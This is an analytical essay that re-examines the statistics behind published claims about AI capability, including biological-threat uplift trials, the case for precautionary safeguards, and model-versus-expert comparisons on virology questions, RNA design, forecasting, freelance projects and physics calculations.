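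In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students worked individually on tasks related to biological threats. All of them had the internet, and some also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive.

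This conclusion depended on a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. OpenAI measured five outcomes, including accuracy, completeness and the time people took. In a footnote, it acknowledged that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed that outcome alone, without the correction. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, called the footnote's reasoning "extremely dubious" and argued that the gain for experts was sizeable. According to Walsh, critics mainly objected that the correction had changed what counted as significant.

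Whether the accuracy result needs correction for multiple comparisons depends on what OpenAI had decided before it saw the data. If accuracy was the main outcome from the start, it needed no correction, and the result for all participants together remains statistically significant. If accuracy was just the best of several results, some correction is appropriate. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary because accuracy and completeness on the same tasks tend to be correlated, and Holm's method would have given the same protection against false positives with more power.

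Suppose half of the 50 experts had GPT-4. The gain of 0.88 points is significant without a correction if individual scores have a standard deviation below about 1.5 points, and with a Bonferroni correction for five outcomes if it is below about 1.2. The correction therefore changes the result only if the standard deviation is between about 1.2 and 1.5. The figures also don't show that experts benefited more than students, because the difference of 0.63 points between their gains would be significant only with a standard deviation below about 0.8.

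### Acting on inconclusive evidence

Anthropic strengthened its safeguards when it released Opus 4 in 2025, although it had not established that the model was dangerous. It describes the decision as precautionary, since its tests could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training develop weapons. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the developer takes precautions until it has good evidence of safety rather than waiting for significant evidence of danger.

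Safeguards can be justified without statistically significant evidence of uplift, because leaving out needed safeguards can do far more harm than adding unneeded ones. Suppose safeguards impose a loss of one unit and would prevent a loss of 1,000 units if a model gives serious uplift. They are worthwhile if the probability of serious uplift is above 0.1%, and none of the trials here comes close to showing that it is lower. The conventional 0.05 threshold is set without regard to these losses.

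Four leading models came out during the trial by Hong and colleagues, according to a researcher who helped run it and wrote about it for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year. Safeguards also take months to build, so a developer that starts only after a trial finds serious uplift may have to delay the model or release it without them. Trials may also understate the danger, because participants can be slow to learn how to use a model well. In this trial, 40% of the participants given models never uploaded an image for help with their experiments.

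Critics can reply that "we can't rule it out" is too easy a standard to meet. A trial with five people per group can rule out very little, so by this standard its failure to find uplift would justify safeguards just as much as a positive result would. The arithmetic about losses has the same weakness, because a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any restriction. Safeguards also block some legitimate scientific questions, which matters more as models become more useful to scientists. The METR post itself reports that the null result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, but there is little point in collecting such evidence if it can never justify relaxing a safeguard.

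The reply is persuasive against precautions that have no stated end. A developer can address it by setting in advance the largest uplift it would accept, then keeping the safeguards until the upper limit of a confidence interval falls below that margin, as in a non-inferiority test. This gives the developer a reason to run larger trials, because small ones produce intervals too wide to justify lifting the safeguards. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the upper limit for completing the laboratory workflow was 6.9 percentage points. That result would meet a margin of 10 points but not one of 5, and only for the models they tested.

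How much precaution is reasonable also depends on whether the developer can reverse its decision. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, and the METR post argues that a few months of somewhat higher risk may then be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, cannot recall the copies, so inconclusive evidence of danger is a much stronger reason to delay publishing them.

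## Retesting published claims that models beat experts

Direct comparisons between models and experts often show larger gaps than uplift trials do, so the gaps are less often due to chance. It is usually harder to establish what the two scores represent than to rule out chance. One of the comparisons below is based on a single task, and another has no human score.

### Virology questions

Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 scored "well above" the expert average is based on a score of 56% for the model and 22.1% for the experts, a gap of 33.9 points. The gap is significant at the 0.05 level unless its standard error exceeds 17.3 points (33.9/1.96). The model's score has a standard error of only 2.8 points, so the expert average would need a standard error of more than about 17 points for the gap not to be significant.

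An older claim shows that the experts' average can't be that uncertain. Each virologist answered questions from their own sub-area, and 22.1% is the average of their scores. In a comparison reported in 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the experts, each on that expert's own questions. That percentage requires a panel of at least 16 people, because beating 14 out of 15 is only 93%.

Chance in the choice of experts or questions doesn't explain the result. The 16 experts averaged 22.1%, so the standard deviation of their scores can't exceed 43 points, which would require each expert to get everything right or everything wrong. Even then, the standard error of their average would be 10.7 points, and the gap would still be three standard errors. With a more realistic standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 25 to 43 points.

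The 94% is a share of experts, so its precision depends on how many experts there were. If o3 beat 15 of 16, the Wilson interval for the share of similar virologists it would beat is 72% to 99%. If it beat 47 of 50, the interval is 84% to 98%. An advantage of this comparison is that o3 and each expert answered the same questions. Anthropic's 56% covers the whole test, so the 33.9-point gap could be slightly too large if the experts' questions were harder than average, or slightly too small if they were easier.

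Scores have risen since o3's 44%. Anthropic reported 57% for Mythos Preview, and its September card gives 58% for Mythos 5.1 on the updated version of the test. These scores are too close to Mythos 5's to show which model is best.

The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring. The experts took the harder version, which gives no credit for partly correct answers. Suppose each question has five statements and mistakes are independent. Someone who judges 74% of statements correctly will get 22% of questions right, and someone who judges 89% correctly will get 56% right. A 34-point gap in test scores could therefore come from a 15-point gap in judging individual statements. The model would still be ahead, but the experts would know much more than a score of 22% suggests.

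Images don't seem to explain the experts' low scores. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of the test with 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and gives an expert average of 21.1% on the text-only questions. That is almost the same as their average on the whole test.

Mythos 5 does outscore virologists on this test, but that doesn't show it is a better virologist, because the test consists of written questions about laboratory problems and involves no laboratory work. The experts also had a time limit and couldn't consult colleagues, unlike in a real laboratory. Models from mid-2025 already outscored experts on this test, yet in the trial by Hong and colleagues, using them didn't measurably help novices complete the laboratory workflow.

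### One RNA task, eight runs

Anthropic concludes in both its June and September cards that its newest model matches "top US labor-market performers" at designing biological sequences and predicting their properties. The evidence is a single exercise run by Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. Participants receive RNA sequences with measured scores, predict the scores of other sequences, and propose new ones that should score highly. Dyno has given the exercise to 57 people since 2018, and Anthropic had each model attempt it eight times.

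Anthropic had set two benchmarks for a model's average score, the 75th percentile of the human participants and the best participant's score. Mythos 5 passed the lower benchmark on both prediction and design. Its prediction score was also above the 90th percentile, and one of its eight runs beat the best human design. Anthropic reports a similar pattern for Mythos 5.1, but doesn't report that either model's average beat the best participant.

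The eight runs show only how repeatable the model's result is on this task. The 95% confidence interval for its average result is plus or minus 0.84 times the standard deviation across runs. With 80 runs, the multiplier would fall to 0.22, but the uncertainty from the choice of task would remain.

That uncertainty could be large. Suppose the model is at the 90th percentile on this task, 1.28 human standard deviations above the average person, and its lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 1. The 95% confidence interval for its average lead on similar tasks would run from −0.7 to 3.2, or from about the 25th percentile to above the 99th. The standard deviation of 1 is invented, and a better estimate would require results from more than one task.

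The run that beat the best human is weaker evidence than it sounds. If Mythos 5 were no better than a randomly chosen participant, there would still be a 12% chance (8/65) that one of its 8 attempts would beat all 57 human attempts. Anthropic also tested several models on more than one score, which gave it several chances to see such a result.

The human percentiles are uncertain too. With 57 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 90th percentile of similar participants runs from the 11th-best score to the second-best. Anthropic calls the participants "candidates", so they may have been applying for jobs, and those who took the test in 2018 had older software than those who took it recently. The instructions limited people to two or three hours, while models had two hours of tool use. Similar time limits are a reasonable way to compare what each can produce in an afternoon, but a model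 can write and run far more code in that time.

Anthropic's charts omit individual runs that scored below the median person, so readers can't use them to calculate the spread of the model's results. Mythos 5 probably does better than most of these people on this task, since its average passed the 75th percentile on both scores. The broader claim about matching top performers isn't supported. One run on each of ten unpublished tasks would be much better evidence for it than 80 runs on this one.

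### A tie between forecasters

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting systems on Metaculus, a forecasting website. It combines each group's forecasts into a team forecast and compares the two teams on the same questions. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935.

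That p-value corresponds to a z-score of about 0.08, so the standard error is 0.26/0.08, or about 3.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the professionals' lead runs from about −6.0 to 6.5 points. Wilson correctly concludes that there isn't enough evidence to say the professionals were ahead.

The 90% interval runs from −5.0 to 5.5 points, so the result shows equivalence only with a margin above about 5.5 points. The professionals' leads in earlier contests help to put that in perspective:

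| Contest | Professionals' lead |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer contest was precise enough to rule out a lead as large as any of those in 2024 and 2025, so too little data alone doesn't explain the tie. But it can't rule out a lead of 4 or 5 points. If the teams really are equal, Metaculus would need about 22 times as many questions to have an 80% chance of showing that they are within 2 points of each other.

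The contest also doesn't show that the bots improved between spring and summer. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784 for that change, which implies a 95% confidence interval from a decline of about 6 points to an improvement of about 8. The improvement since the second quarter of 2025 is much larger, at 19.8 points. Wilson reports that the professionals' lead in that quarter was significant, so the lead's standard error was at most 10.2 points. The improvement is therefore significant too, unless that standard error was between about 9.6 and 10.2. The questions and bots changed between contests, so some of the improvement could come from questions that were easier for bots.

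Although the teams tied, four of the ten professionals scored higher than every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Combining forecasts apparently helped the bots catch up. The choice of bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. For a fair test, the organizers have to choose the ten best bots using other questions, or the team will include some that were just lucky on the questions being scored.

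Others use "parity" more loosely. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, another forecasting test. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, explains that this means the two are "statistically indistinguishable". That doesn't establish parity without a margin for how small the difference must be.

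### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance work, such as product design, architecture and data analysis. It uses 240 projects, each paired with the work a professional produced for it. Human graders compare the agent's work with the professional's and rate it as worse (or unacceptable to a reasonable client), as good, or better. The automation rate is the share of projects rated as good or better.

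On the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic reports a success rate of 41.3% for the model, compared with 2.5% for the best agent in the original 2025 study. Fable 5.2 probably succeeded on 99 of 240 projects, because all four rates in Anthropic's table match whole numbers of projects out of 240, but two of them don't match any out of the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues keep private. The Wilson interval is 35% to 48% if the projects are treated as independent.

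The 41.3% includes ties, so it isn't a win rate. If two equally skilled freelancers did every project and graders rated half the pairs as equal, each freelancer's work would be rated at least as good as the other's 75% of the time. The rate that represents parity therefore rises with the share of ties, and it is above 50% whenever there are any.

The result does show that Fable 5.2's work was worse than the professionals' on these projects. Even if all 99 successes were wins rather than ties, the professionals' work would have been better on the other 141. On that assumption, McNemar's test gives z = (141 − 99)/√240, or 2.71, and a p-value of 0.007. If some of the successes were ties, the professionals' lead would be larger.

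But the professionals' work is a demanding baseline. Mazeika and colleagues bought most of it as samples of past projects and excluded projects that failed their reviews, so the baseline consists of finished, successful work. A newly hired freelancer would sometimes misunderstand the brief or deliver something unacceptable. The index has only one human result per project, so we can't tell from it how often a second professional would match the first. If a second professional did so 70% of the time, Fable 5.2's 41.3% would look much closer to human performance.

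Grading may now cause more error than the number of projects does. Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed more than 94% of the time, but the agents they tested almost always failed. Two graders who each passed 3% of the work at random would also agree 94% of the time. At a success rate of 41%, random graders would agree only about half the time, so measuring agreement again would be far more informative. Graders also know which work is the professional's, because they use it as the reference, and this could bias them in either direction.

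Fable 5.2's result is good evidence that it can complete a large minority of these projects to a professional standard. Its 20-point lead over Opus 5.5, the next-best model in Anthropic's table, is nearly five standard errors even in an unpaired test. Neither result supports a claim that the model beats freelancers.

### Physics calculations near the ceiling

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems, mostly by adapting calculations from their own research, and each has an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with web access, at an average cost of under $3 per problem, and 46 without web access.

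The exact 95% confidence interval is 89.4% to 99.9% for 49 out of 50 and 80.8% to 97.8% for 46 out of 50. These intervals treat the problems as independent, although some are linked. For example, another agent, GLM 5.3, made a sign error early in a set of electronic-structure problems, and the error spoiled its later answers. Each agent attempted the full set of problems only once under each condition, so there is no direct measure of how much its score would change on a second attempt.

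The test is too easy to rank the leading agents. Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems with web access, and Astra solved the same 46 and 3 more, which gives p = 0.25 on the exact version of McNemar's test. Astra's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash is clear, because Astra solved all 34 problems that Gemini solved and 15 more (p = 0.00006).

Chandra and colleagues conclude that the agents can now calculate as well as world experts. They estimate that an expert in the relevant area could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. But they don't report scores for people who attempted the problems under test conditions, so there is no measured difference between agents and experts to test.

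The answer key happens to provide a partial human baseline. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The experts corrected these errors, which showed that Astra's answers were right. If there were three such errors, the experts' original solutions were right on at most 47 of the 50 problems, fewer than Astra solved.

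Errors in the answer key matter more when a model gets nearly everything right than when it scores 50%, because just three of them can account for most of its apparent failures. Without the corrections in this example, Astra would have scored 46 instead of 49, and its failure rate would have been 8% instead of 2%.

But checking only the answers on which the model and the key disagree can raise the model's score and never lower it, because nobody would notice an error that both shared. Shared errors are unlikely when the solutions are independent and the answers can't be guessed, but some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so a few solutions may not have been independent. Chandra and colleagues also adjusted the key for two problems with ambiguous conventions after seeing the agents' answers. Even if both problems counted against Astra, it would have solved 47,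 with an interval of 83.5% to 98.7%.

The experts' original solutions don't provide a full baseline either. The experts chose problems they knew how to solve, often with their own earlier code, and had no fixed time limit. On the one problem that Astra missed, the expert had started from the answer and looked for an equation that would produce it, an advantage no solver could have.

A proper comparison would give the problems to other specialists in the same areas. With only 50 problems, though, the test could show that Astra was better only if those specialists did fairly badly. If they also missed the problem that Astra missed, they would need to fail at least six others, scoring 43 or lower. If they solved it, they would need to fail at least eight others, scoring 42 or lower. The test could not statistically distinguish Astra from experts who solved 90% of the problems.

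There is strong evidence that Astra can reliably do well-defined calculations of this kind. It almost certainly does them far more cheaply than an expert, since a day of an expert's time costs much more than $3. The idea that it makes fewer mistakes than specialists is plausible but untested. Chandra and colleagues don't extend their claim to research as a whole, where physicists must also choose worthwhile questions and turn them into calculations.

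### The five comparisons side by side

| Claim | Design | Gap | Main source of error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 outscores virologists | Written test, with experts answering in their own sub-areas | 33.9 points | Choice of experts | Holds for the test, but not shown for laboratory work |
| Mythos 5 matches top performers at sequence design and prediction | One task, 57 people, eight model runs | Above the 75th percentile on design and the 90th on prediction | Only one task | Not shown beyond this task |
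| Bots are level with professional forecasters | Two teams on shared questions | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points (−6.0 to 6.5) | Number of questions | Holds only with a margin above about 5.5 points |
| Fable 5.2 matches professional freelancers | 240 projects, each with one professional's work | At least as good on 41.3% (35% to 48%) | Grading and the choice of human work | Holds for a large minority of projects, but fails overall |
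| GPT-6 Astra matches expert physicists at calculation | 50 problems, one run, no separate human test | Not measured; the model solved 98% (89.4% to 99.9%) | No independent expert scores | High accuracy holds, but the comparison is untested |
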